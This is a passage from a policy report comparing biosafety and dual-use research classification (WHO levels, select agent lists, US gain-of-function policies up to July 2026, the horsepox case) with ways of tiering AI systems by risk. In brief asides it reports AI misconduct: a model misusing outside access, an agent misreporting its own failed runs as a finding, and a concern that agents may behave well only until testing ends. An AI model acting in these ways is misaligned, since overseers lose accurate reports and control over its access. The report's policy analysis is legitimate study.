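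WHO still has three tiers of safeguards, called core requirements, heightened control measures and maximum containment measures, but it no longer assigns them automatically by type of organism. The US manual, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, has moved in a similar direction. It keeps the four levels but describes its core principle as "protocol-driven risk assessment", since no single document could cover every combination of risks and precautions.

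The main drawback of assessing each case is that different assessors may reach different answers. WHO expects results to "vary considerably from laboratory to laboratory", and regards much of this variation as appropriate because laboratories have different staff, buildings and budgets. But an inspector who finds two laboratories doing the same work under different precautions would need to know whether their circumstances differ or one has made a mistake.

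In *An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment*, Cena-Diez (2026) tries to make the assessments more consistent. The assessor starts with the risk group, rates how much exposure the procedure creates, adjusts for other factors, and reads the biosafety level from a grid. The method also adds an official "BSL-2+" between levels 2 and 3, which is roughly where the US manual already puts HIV. The results matched WHO and US recommendations in all six case studies, but this is weak evidence because Cena-Diez built the method partly from those recommendations. Agreement between separate assessors is still untested. The target for the planned test is a kappa of at least 0.60, close to the 0.64 in Cihon and colleagues' study of AI agents.

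An AI tier based only on a model's abilities resembles a risk group, and the chat assistant, the coding assistant and the always-on agent resemble three procedures using the same organism. WHO's experience is therefore a reason to assess the deployment as well as the model. It is a weaker reason to assess every AI system individually, because that would give up the advance commitment that makes tiers useful and give the company a new chance to argue for weaker safeguards with each product. A laboratory has less to gain from a lenient assessment, since its own staff would be the first to get infected.

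### The select agent list

Biosafety is about accidents, while biosecurity is about theft and deliberate misuse. For biosecurity, the United States still uses a list of names. Laws passed in 2002 require the health and agriculture departments to keep lists of "select agents", organisms and toxins that could pose a severe threat to people, animals or plants. Officials must review the lists at least every two years. The Congressional Research Service counted 68 entries in August 2024. There were 234 institutions and 8,516 people registered to work with select agents in 2022.

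The rules are much stricter than the biosafety manual, which is only advisory. Everyone with access must pass an FBI background check, institutions must control their stocks, and violations can bring up to ten years in prison. *Committee Findings and Conclusions*, a chapter of a 2010 study for the US National Academies, describes their main purpose as restricting access to organisms and toxins usable as weapons. The rules work best for known stocks, because each registered sender passes the organism and its legal status to a registered recipient, creating a chain of custody.

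The select agent list often differs from the biosafety levels in which organisms it treats as dangerous. All the organisms that need level 4 laboratories are select agents, but so are some that can be handled at level 2. An organism might be easy to contain but attractive as a weapon, or it might ruin farmers without making anyone ill. Officials also consider public perception, intelligence reports and the availability of treatments when deciding what to list. As the National Academies committee put it, "select agent" is a policy designation rather than a scientific description.

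The list's weakness is that it can only contain organisms that people already know about. When a new pathogen appears, scientists have to name and study it before officials can consider listing it. Until then, anyone can possess it without breaking the select agent rules. The committee thought this was acceptable for natural diseases, since the rules were meant to make the most dangerous known organisms harder to get. Synthetic biology made the problem more pressing, because if researchers can build an organism that has never existed in nature, it won't be on the list.

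Even existing names can be unclear. *Bacillus anthracis*, which causes anthrax, is a close relative of the common soil bacterium *Bacillus cereus*. Scientists occasionally find *B. cereus* strains that carry part of what makes anthrax deadly, and these are hard to assign to either species.

### Classification and prediction

In 2006 a US government advisory board asked for an expert study of whether a rule based on genetic sequence could replace the list. Under such a rule, officials would use an organism's DNA to predict properties such as its ability to cause disease, and would regulate the organism if the predicted properties were dangerous enough. NIH commissioned the study, and the National Research Council published it in 2010 as *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents*.

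The committee concluded that this kind of prediction was not feasible, for two reasons. First, no amount of biology could predict a policy decision that also depends on economics and intelligence reports. The second reason would apply even if biology were all that mattered. Whether an organism causes disease depends on how it interacts with its host and surroundings, and nobody could work that out from the sequence alone. The National Research Council arranged the problem in order of difficulty:

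1. Predict what a single protein does.
2. Predict what a group of proteins does when they work together.
3. Predict how a whole organism behaves in a controlled environment.
4. Predict how two or more organisms interact in nature.

Disease and contagion belong to the fourth step. In 2010 scientists had only partial success with the first.

A virus's genetic sequence can be a misleading guide to how dangerous it is. The smallpox virus has 64 virulence genes, which help it survive in a host and cause disease. Cowpox has more, but in people it causes only a local sore. A rule that counted these genes would have ranked cowpox above smallpox. Sequence can also make a virus look safer than it is. The 1918 influenza virus was associated with 50 million deaths, but it lacks one of the best-known genetic signs of a highly dangerous flu strain.

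Very small differences can also matter a great deal. In one test of how well computers predict protein shapes, two of the proteins differed at only 3 of 56 positions but folded into completely different shapes. The teams that predicted both shapes correctly seem to have known about the earlier work behind the proteins' design. A vaccine strain may likewise differ from a deadly virus at only a few positions.

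The National Research Council committee concluded that it was not possible to predict whether a sequence would be dangerous. It proposed that a rule could instead depend on whether the sequence belonged to a family already on the list. The committee called this classification, as opposed to prediction, and found that existing technology could do it.

The basic procedure is to compare a new sequence with groups of known sequences. Let *d(z, g)* be the distance between a new sequence *z* and a known group *g*, and let *r(g)* be how much variation experts accept within that group. The rule is:

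find the nearest group *g*; if *d(z, g)* ≤ *r(g)*, give *z* the name of that group; otherwise, call *z* novel.

A sequence within the range of a listed virus is regulated even if a mutation has made it harmless, while one within the range of an unlisted relative is not regulated even if it is dangerous. A sequence in the gap between the two ranges is unregulated until scientists learn more about it, however close it is to the listed virus. The committee accepted these errors because the rule was only meant to settle which sequences the law covered.

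Experts have to draw each range separately, because no single percentage of similarity works for every organism. They might draw a tight boundary around a vaccine strain and a wider one around the virus it came from. The ranges contain huge numbers of sequences that nobody will ever make. The smallpox genome is about 186,000 letters long, and each letter can change to any of three others, so the number of versions with exactly ten changes is

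C(186,000, 10) × 3¹⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁵⁰,

where C(186,000, 10) is the number of ways to choose ten positions. Most of these would probably not work as viruses. A prediction rule would need to know which ones do, while a classification rule can regulate all of them, since it hardly matters if the law covers a genome that nobody has any reason to build.

An expert can always draw the boundaries so that every known sequence gets the right label. Perfect accuracy on known sequences is therefore no evidence that a classification rule is good, and the rule has to be tested on new ones. Likewise, if designers adjusted an AI tier scheme until every existing product landed where they wanted, its accuracy on those products would be no evidence that the scheme was good.

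Companies that make DNA to order had a practical need for classification. The law required them to know whether an order was for a select agent, and the regulations covered genetic material that could produce "infectious forms" of a virus. But nobody can tell from a sequence alone whether a changed virus would be infectious. Classification would give the companies a clearer way to tell which orders were covered. The committee estimated that covering all 82 agents then listed would require 82 separate lists of genetic parts, several thousand statistical profiles and a small full-time staff. It suggested concentrating on the most dangerous agents, but did not recommend that the government build the system.

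### A yellow flag for uncertain cases

A clear legal line leaves out worrying sequences that don't amount to a complete select agent, and it can help people who want to stay just outside it. For these cases the committee proposed a "yellow flag", which would be advisory and wouldn't itself stop a sale. A central database would hold sequences of concern, such as a gene found to make an organism more harmful. A DNA company that received a matching order might contact the customer to check that they were legitimate and understood the possible danger.

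Scientific working groups would review the evidence on each flagged sequence. They could propose it for the select agent list, ask for more research or remove the flag. Since a flag carried no penalty, officials could add one on weak evidence and remove it later. The National Academies committee thought predictions should be used at this stage as they improved. A prediction that is right 80% of the time might be reliable enough to justify phoning a customer, but it would be far too unreliable to justify sending someone to prison.

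### What has changed since 2010

Prediction has improved most at the first step, the shape of a single protein. In a 2008 contest described by the National Research Council, entrants produced a good model for only 5 of 13 proteins with no known structure to copy from. AlphaFold now predicts the shapes of most single proteins well. The design of whole genomes from scratch has also advanced since the council's committee called it "science fiction". In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of roughly 300 designs worked.

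These viruses were small and modelled on one that scientists had studied for decades, and the researchers had to grow the candidates to find out which worked. Neither advance shows that anyone can predict from a new virus's genome how it would spread among people or how ill it would make them. But the committee had argued that reliable prediction would also make design possible, since someone who can tell which sequences are dangerous can search for them. Better prediction would therefore help both regulators and attackers.

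### What carries over to AI

A structural tier for AI is a form of classification. An assessor can often establish that a system has long-term memory, or that its developer trained it to plan over long periods, without being able to predict what it will do. The 2010 study supports using such facts in law, because developers need to know whether a rule applies to them before any harm occurs. It does not support the further claim that a system's architecture reveals how dangerous it is.

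Classification is useful in biology largely because people already know a lot about each class. Anthrax is on the list because scientists know what it does, and the committee considered experience the only reliable guide to an organism's danger. AI regulators have much less experience. An assessor may correctly identify an always-on agent with long-term memory but still learn little about its risk if nobody knows how often such agents cause harm. The experiments on memory have begun to provide this knowledge, but they also found that the effect depends heavily on what the memory contains.

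As in biology, close relatives in AI can behave very differently. Claude Mythos 5 misused outside access far more often than Mythos 5.2, which nobody could have predicted from their shared name. AI systems can also be harder to identify than organisms. Two laboratories can compare a DNA sequence letter by letter, but the assessors in Cihon and colleagues' study often disagreed about what actions an agent could take, and the documents for Anthropic's security tests were wrong about internet access. Structural rules are likely to work best for properties that leave a clear record, such as how a developer trained a model.

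AI developers also have an advantage over biologists. Biologists can't infect people to see what happens, and for some select agents they have no suitable animal substitute, but an AI company can run its model thousands of times in a simulated environment. A performance test is more like growing the organism than reading its genome, so the failure of prediction in biology is not an argument against testing AI. AI is most like biology in the case of the long-term planning agents that worry Cohen and colleagues. These agents might behave well until a test is over, and an experiment that would show whether they are dangerous may be too dangerous to run, as it may be for a new human virus.

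## What did dual-use research oversight learn from sorting experiments by outcome?

US officials who oversee dual-use research have sorted experiments mainly by the results they might produce, such as a virus that spreads more easily or a vaccine that stops working. The organism alone is a poor guide to risk, because an experiment can make a mild virus dangerous and plenty of work on deadly viruses is harmless. Some of the officials' policies covered an experiment only if its organism was also on a list. The current policy, from July 2026, has no list of organisms, and it bans federal funding for some work that earlier policies only sent to reviewers.

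Wolinetz (2024), a former head of science policy at NIH, told a US Senate committee that officials had developed each existing policy in reaction to the obvious threat of the time.

### The Fink report's seven experiments

In 2001, Australian scientists trying to make mice infertile added a gene to mousepox, a virus that does not infect people. The altered virus unexpectedly killed even some vaccinated mice, which raised the fear that someone could do the same to smallpox. Later that year, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States.

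The National Research Council asked a committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink how to keep biology from helping terrorists. Its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, is usually known as the Fink report. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, begin their history of US oversight with it. The committee proposed that experts review any experiment that would:

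1. show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
2. make a microbe resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
3. make a pathogen more harmful, or make a harmless microbe cause disease;
4. make a pathogen spread more easily;
5. change which species a pathogen can infect;
6. help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection;
7. make it possible to use a biological agent or toxin as a weapon.

The list names no organisms, so it applies to mousepox as much as to smallpox. But reviewers using it might still have missed the mousepox experiment, because the scientists did not expect the result. Sorting by outcome requires a prediction, and the 2010 study of select agents found that nobody could reliably predict an organism's danger from its genes. It helps reviewers that researchers usually know what they are trying to make. If a grant proposal aims to make a flu virus spread between mammals, a reviewer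 can put it in the fourth class without predicting whether it will work.

### The 2012 policy's two lists

In 2011 scientists announced that they had made a version of the bird flu virus H5N1 that could pass between mammals. Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, describes how H5N1 researchers voluntarily halted their work during the controversy that followed. In March 2012 the US government issued its first general policy on dual-use research of concern. A project had to meet three conditions to fall under it:

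- it used one of 15 listed agents and toxins, such as Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium or highly pathogenic bird flu;
- it could be expected to produce one of seven listed effects;
- someone could directly misapply the results to pose a significant threat.

The list of seven effects merged some of the Fink report's categories and added two: making a host population more susceptible to an agent, and recreating a listed agent that was eradicated or extinct. A 2014 companion policy made universities responsible for finding such research.

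The list of agents let most researchers tell quickly whether the policy applied to their work. A scientist who worked with none of the 15 could stop at the first condition, without having to imagine how a terrorist might use the results. But the policy did not cover any other agents, including the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS.

### Pandemic potential

In October 2014 the White House paused funding for some gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The term covers routine laboratory techniques, but in policy debates it usually means work that could make a pathogen more dangerous. The Congressional Research Service (2025) attributes the pause to the debate over H5N1 studies and to a separate series of accidents at government laboratories.

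The 2017 guidance that ended the pause applied to "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens" rather than to a list of agents. A pathogen had pandemic potential if it was likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and likely to cause serious illness or death. It counted as enhanced if researchers had made it more transmissible or more harmful. Reviewers then had to decide whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. This definition could cover SARS-like viruses, but a university could no longer look up a name to find out whether the rules applied.

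COVID-19 prompted the next change. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a reposted news report from *Science*, also mentions concern about US-funded studies in Wuhan, China, that had manipulated bat viruses. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) kept both earlier approaches and put them in separate categories:

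| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Organism | All select agents, all of risk group 4, most of risk group 3 | Any pathogen with pandemic potential, or one that the work could give that potential |
| Effects | Nine, including greater spread, drug resistance and a changed host range | Four: greater spread in people, greater harm to people, escape from human immunity, or use or recreation of certain pathogens |
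| Harm | Someone could misuse the results with little or no modification | A significant threat to public health, health systems or national security |
| Who reviews it | The institution and the funding agency | The same, plus the agency's parent department |

Category 1 covered far more than the 15 agents listed in 2012, including 68 select agents. Officials individually exempted some pathogens, including HIV and the tuberculosis bacterium, which are both in risk group 3. If a new pathogen had no risk group yet, the institution had to determine which biosafety level it needed. Pathogens needing level 3 or 4 fell under Category 1, so the category could grow without officials updating a list.

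Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's oversight as too weak, gave this policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was in many ways clearer and more specific than the old guidance.

The 2024 US oversight policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older policies still applied in the meantime. Under its *Implementation Update* (2025), NIH began terminating or suspending research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function. The replacement arrived more than ten months after the deadline.

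### The policy of July 2026

On 28 July, the White House released the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which is dated 20 July. The government describes it as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, likewise contrasts the earlier "limited list of regulated pathogens" with a focus on consequences.

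That description is only partly right. The 2017 guidance and Category 2 already did without a list of organisms, and the new policy still has a list of effects. Dangerous gain-of-function research is work with a biological agent that could have one of seven outcomes:

1. making the agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating "mirror organisms", built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules;
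2. disrupting a helpful immune response or a vaccine;
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

These are almost the same seven effects as in 2012. The main change is that they now apply to any microorganism or toxin that can harm a living thing, rather than to 15 agents.

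The research must also meet a second test, that it "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The policy defines these as substantial harm to areas such as public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment. One example is a surge in hospital admissions that stops a health system from working properly. The harm may also come from an "information hazard", or knowledge that is dangerous to spread. Under a footnote, officials should weigh any contribution to medicines and vaccines against the possible harm, so a project's benefits can affect how they classify it as well as whether they approve it.

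The second test has to exclude a lot of routine work. Biologists often add antibiotic-resistance genes to bacteria so that they can tell which cells have taken up new DNA. Read literally, the third outcome could cover some of this work, which stays outside the policy only because of the judgement that nothing terrible could follow from it.

### Dangerous and potentially dangerous research

The 2026 policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research but allows it for "potential" gain-of-function research after a review. Both have to meet the test of societal consequences. The difference lies in how likely one of the seven outcomes is. Let *p* be the chance that an experiment produces a listed outcome. For research that passes the consequences test, the rule is roughly:

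- **Banned:** the researchers seek or achieve the outcome, or *p* is a "substantial risk".
- **Allowed after review:** *p* is lower than that, but still a "non-trivial likelihood".
- **No special review:** experts would consider the outcome technically possible but highly unlikely.

The policy uses the phrase "non-trivial likelihood" to define having "the potential" for an outcome. Officials took that definition almost word for word from the 2024 policy, which used it to explain "reasonably anticipated". Neither policy attaches a number to "non-trivial likelihood", and the new one does not define "substantial risk" at all. If one university set the threshold for substantial risk at 20% and another set it at 2%, an experiment with a 10% chance of making a virus more transmissible would go to review at the first and be ineligible for funding at the second.

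The U.S. Government requires anyone applying for federal life sciences funding to make the first decision about whether their project meets either definition, and to state it in writing. If the project might, the researcher and a committee at the institution compare its risks and benefits. If the funding agency is still interested, the researcher and committee write a fuller assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The plan must include changes to the experiment that ensure it involves no dangerous gain-of-function research. Confusingly, the definitions add that the plan is "not a plan on how to allow for" potential gain-of-function research either, although the review exists to permit such research.

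A single review body then advises the agency, normally within 90 days. Its members are to include experts in fields from microbiology to ethics and law enforcement, and they must not have conflicts of interest with the researchers. The policy describes it as an "independent third-party" body. It is independent of the researchers and, to some extent, of each separate agency, but not of the government, since federal funding agencies set it up and officials can sit on it.

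Researchers who discover mid-project that their work may be dangerous must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Institutions or scientists that fail to recognise and report such research can lose their current funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. Each year, the review body may also audit up to 25% of negative declarations, which state that a project is neither dangerous nor potentially dangerous. At the maximum rate, a scientist who wrongly made five such declarations would have a 1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 76% chance of being audited at least once. But the audits are optional, and checking a quarter of all negative declarations would be a huge workload for one board.

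People face penalties for declaring too little but only delay and paperwork for declaring too much, so a cautious university will probably send the board many harmless projects.

### The exemption for computation

The ban does not cover purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on the government's lists of foreign concerns. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent. In principle, a federally funded team could design a more transmissible virus on a computer, as long as it did not propose to make it.

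Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy recognises the risks of AI but does not ban its use in hazardous biological projects. Instead, the White House promised that a group of officials would monitor the combination of AI and biology.

The exemption made more sense when designs rarely worked. Someone still has to build a virus before it can infect anyone, but a published design might be useful to people who would never apply for a federal grant. The policy counts information hazards as a possible harm in laboratory research, so it is odd that a dangerous design can be exempt from the ban because nobody has made it yet.

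### The horsepox experiment under each policy

In 2017 news emerged that scientists at the University of Alberta had made horsepox virus from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox that scientists believed no longer existed in nature. The team wanted to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox itself is not known to be a serious threat to people, but critics feared the team had shown others how to recreate smallpox, which can kill about three in ten people it infects.

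Suppose a US university had asked for federal money to do the same work. The four policies give these results:

| Policy | What decides the case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Horsepox is not one of the 15 agents | Not covered |
| 2017 | Horsepox is unlikely to cause a human pandemic | Not covered |
| 2024 | Horsepox is not on the Category 1 list, and is unlikely to cause a pandemic | Not covered |
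| 2026 | The aim is to recreate an extinct agent | Banned if it could have significant negative societal consequences |

The 2012 policy included the recreation of extinct agents among its seven effects, but it applied only to 15 listed agents. The list included smallpox but not a method that could be used to make it. The 2024 policy had a similar gap. It required the highest level of review for work that would recreate an extinct pathogen with pandemic potential, but a footnote identified the current eradicated or extinct pathogens as the two forms of smallpox and the 1918 flu virus, without mentioning horsepox.

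Under the 2026 policy, the project clearly meets the first test if horsepox counts as extinct. Reasonable reviewers could disagree about the second. An accidental release would probably do little harm to people, and the vaccine would count in the project's favour, but publishing the method might count as an information hazard.

The middle tier, potential gain-of-function research, does not solve this problem because it addresses uncertainty about whether an experiment will produce a listed outcome, not about how much harm would follow. The horsepox team set out to produce a listed outcome, so its work is banned if reviewers decide that the consequences could be severe, and falls outside both definitions if they decide otherwise.

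The ban would not have covered the actual experiment anyway, because Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a private American company, paid for it and the work took place in Canada. All four policies depend mainly on the US government's power to withhold funding. If the university had received any US federal funding for life sciences, the 2026 policy would have required it to assess the horsepox project and to report the project if it met either definition, but would not have stopped the work. Its drafters acknowledge that banning such research throughout the United States would require an act of Congress.

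The main danger in the horsepox case, as with the chat assistant, was the knowledge it could spread. A rule based on the organism's properties does not cover that danger.

### Criticism and the government's reply

Lipsitch, who wanted tighter controls, was less impressed with the 2026 policy than he had been with the 2024 one. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, he thought its implementation could range from "too permissive to too restrictive". The president's 2025 order had already listed the same seven outcomes. Experts quoted by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health had called that order vague and too broad, and warned that it could restrict useful, low-risk studies.

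ASM (2026), a society of microbiologists, objected that the policy's broad categories could stop work needed to fight infectious diseases. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safer facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting research that helps detect and treat illness. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the consultant Brenna Doran asked what gap in existing safeguards another committee would fill. The horsepox case is a possible example of such a gap, but the new policy would not have stopped that work either.

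The government has mostly defended the policy's aims. HHS's *Trump Administration Releases New Government-Wide Policy to End Dangerous High-Risk Research* (2026) presents it as a comprehensive framework. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director welcomed the first explicit ban on research that could endanger American lives. The policy itself addresses the charge of over-breadth more directly. It does not prohibit essential medical products or countermeasures against biological weapons, and it rests on the claim that there are "clear cases" in which the risks outweigh the benefits. Such cases probably exist, but the definition also covers many that are far from clear, and scientists cannot tell from a general assurance about medical products which early experiments count as developing one.

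Later guidance was supposed to address the criticism that the policy was vague. Counting from 20 July, the review body was due by 18 October 2026, and the funding agencies' guidance for institutions was due within 120 days, by 17 November. Neither appears to be public as of early December. Another passage in the policy gives departments 180 days to issue guidance, until mid-January 2027, so some agencies may not consider themselves late. But NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) used the 120-day deadline. Under that notice, projects that NIH had already flagged stay paused until its own requirements are ready, so the vague wording has the same effect as a ban for the scientists working on them.

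### Clear lists or broad judgement?

Institutions had trouble even with the 2024 policy, which Lipsitch considered relatively clear. In October 2024 Gillum and colleagues held a two-day workshop with 45 biosafety officers, researchers and other staff who would have had to apply it. Participants supported its goals but struggled to tell what it covered. One asked, "How on earth are you defining 'reasonably'?" The policy defined "reasonably anticipated" in terms of a non-trivial likelihood, but this evidently did not help much. Another suggested attaching high, medium or low confidence to assessments, as intelligence agencies do.

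Participants also did not know what a plan to reduce risk should contain, or who would inspect their laboratories. Several feared that institutions would interpret the same rules differently. Gillum and colleagues invited people through professional networks and held the workshop before the policy was due to take effect, so their results show what experienced staff expected to go wrong rather than how often it did.

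One participant worried about having to review every experiment that changed the host range of ordinary *E. coli*, which scientists at the university did "all the time". Category 1 would not have covered most of that work, because it applied only to experiments with listed organisms. But the 2026 policy has no such list, and a university can exclude the work only if it judges that the consequences would not be serious or that the outcome is very unlikely.

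Gillum and colleagues found no agreed solution to this problem. One participant said that people need guidance and a list would help, but "things that are outside the list are now automatically okay". The horsepox experiment shows that this fear is realistic. A broad test can catch such a case, but it makes thousands of other scientists less certain whether it covers their work.

Lawyers call this a choice between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, takes more work to write than a standard, such as a duty to drive safely, but is easier to apply because the hard decisions have already been made. Rules therefore tend to suit decisions that come up often, and standards suit rare cases that differ from one another. The 2026 policy applies a standard to a very common decision, since every scientist who wants federal life sciences money has to make the declaration. The workshop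 participants had asked for detailed examples of covered and exempt experiments, which would make the policy more like a rule without bringing back a fixed list of organisms.

AI regulators face both kinds of decision. Companies set up and change large numbers of agents, and few companies could wait 90 days for a board to judge each one, so a checklist of permissions and approval steps is appealing. New frontier models are much rarer, so a board could take the time to consider more broadly what might happen, though its members would still need to agree on how likely harm must be to count as a "substantial risk".

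## Where does each method misclassify?

Reviewers who oversee biology research have sometimes restricted harmless work and sometimes let dangerous work through, and AI risk tiers can go wrong in the same two ways. When a dangerous system is rated too low, the people it harms suffer most of the consequences, while rating a harmless system too high costs its developer and users time and money. Performance tiers and structural tiers both produce both kinds of error, but for different reasons.

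### When test scores overstate the danger

By 2025, leading language models were outscoring experts on written biology tests, including questions about how to fix a failed experiment. A tier rule based on those tests would have classified the models as a serious help to a novice trying to make a virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested in a laboratory whether models helped novices that much.

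Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI tools. The others could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants got goals but no instructions. The main outcome was whether they completed three tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing virus particles. The researchers used a type of virus that is not known to cause disease.

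Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Across all the tasks combined, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

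The study suggests that the benchmarks overstated the models' usefulness because experts write the questions, and a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

A rule based on the written tests may therefore have raised a false alarm about novices using mid-2025 models. But the trial is weak evidence that AI made no difference. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also had at most 156 hours each, while Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year. Newer models may help more. A trained biologist who can spot bad advice might already have got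 more out of the old ones, so a high tier could be right for the threat from experts even if it was wrong for the threat from novices.

### When tests understate ability

Tests can also make a model look weaker than it is, which leads to misses. EconoTimes (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, when the foundation that runs the benchmark used its standard software to connect the model to the test, and 99.9% when it used a different adapter. If a tier had started at 80%, the choice of software would have decided the model's tier. A safety buffer of five or ten points would not have covered the gap.

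The lower score may be valid for comparing models, since a standard setup makes the comparison fair. But a risk tier depends on the most a model can do, and an attacker can use whichever setup works best.

It is often hard to tell how much a test understated a model's ability. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, to a standard a paying client would accept. The best agent completed 2.5% when the benchmark came out. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, but the testers had both switched to newer models and improved the software around them. The research group Epoch AI thinks the first round of testing probably failed to bring out the models' full ability. But Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* also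 notes that the top scores had stayed under 5% even after testing improved, so newer models probably account for much of the later rise. Running the original models again with the new software would show how much the first round understated their ability.

Even a perfect measurement of ability would miss dangers that come from deployment, such as the saved notes that made Claude Sonnet 4.6 act unsafely in the memory experiments. It could also overstate the risk of a model with excellent hacking skills that a company uses only to sort customer emails into folders, with no way to send anything out.

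### Two models with about the same score

Benchmarks can also hide differences between models. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of ability and separately tests models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) compared six models on such tasks in November. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied on the index, but Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable.

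Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the work scores come from a list of requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. A model that scores 65% has met 65% of the requirements, but only a score of 100% would make it safe to hand the task over. They also give several reasons why benchmarks differ from real work, including that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models for them. In the October round, an earlier Astra model ran a pilot experiment with an output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

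An index also averages over different skills. Lee's earlier breakdown in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but behind it on software engineering (164 to 167). A regulator worried about cyberattacks might care more about the software engineering scores.

Whether the 17-point gap would cause a misclassification depends on where the tier begins. If it began at 75% of Epoch's requirements, a rule that used only the index would misclassify one of the two models. If it began at the full standard for an employee, both models would belong below it, since none of the six met that standard on any task. A regulator who took the top index scores as proof that the models could replace staff would then wrongly place both in the tier.

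Epoch's own scores are uncertain too. The October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so a 50-point change on one task moves the average by about 4.5 points. Epoch had also dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, so the average leaves out some work that a model could already do. The results show that a benchmark can be a poor guide to practical ability, but the tasks are office work and don't measure the ability to cause harm.

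### Errors in structural tiers

Structural rules overstate the risk of a harmless product when it has a feature that is sometimes dangerous. For example, ARC rates the read-only assistant as high risk because it has long-term memory. ARC would also give the top score for both autonomy and memory to an agent that waters a greenhouse day and night, remembers when it last watered each bed, and opens the valves without asking anyone. The always-on agent that holds its owner's credentials gets the same scores, although the worst the greenhouse agent can do is overwater the plants.

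These errors could be common because the features are common. Liu and colleagues rated four of seven typical agents as high risk, and Cihon and colleagues put eight of ten applications at the highest level for actions. Nobody established how many of those systems were harmless, so neither figure is a false-alarm rate. But a regulator can't use a rule that puts most of the market in its top tier to decide which systems to look at first.

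The most serious misses are systems whose knowledge makes them dangerous, such as the chat assistant that can guide someone through making a pathogen. ARC gives a high rating to anything public-facing, so it would catch this assistant once the company released it, but it would give the same rating to every other public chat assistant, including one with almost no knowledge of viruses.

In the laboratory trial, the AI group mostly got advice and did the experiments by hand. The results suggest that a structural rule that ignored this kind of help would have missed little for novices using mid-2025 models. But the next chat assistant can have the same structural properties and be far more useful to an attacker, which only testing would reveal.

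A structural rule can also miss a dangerous system if the form recording the system's properties is wrong. In Anthropic's security tests, for example, such a form would have been wrong about internet access.

### How far do lists of organisms agree?

Sorting systems by structure may be less objective than a defender of structural tiers might claim, even if most of these errors come from badly chosen features. In biology, an organism's species is usually a matter of fact, but assigning it to a risk group takes judgement, and governments judge differently.

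*Comparison and Analysis of Biological Agent Category Lists* (Tian and Zheng, 2014) compares the risk groups that NIH, the European Union and China assigned to dangerous bacteria and viruses. China numbers its groups in reverse, with 1 as the most dangerous, so the table converts its numbers to make 4 the most dangerous group throughout.

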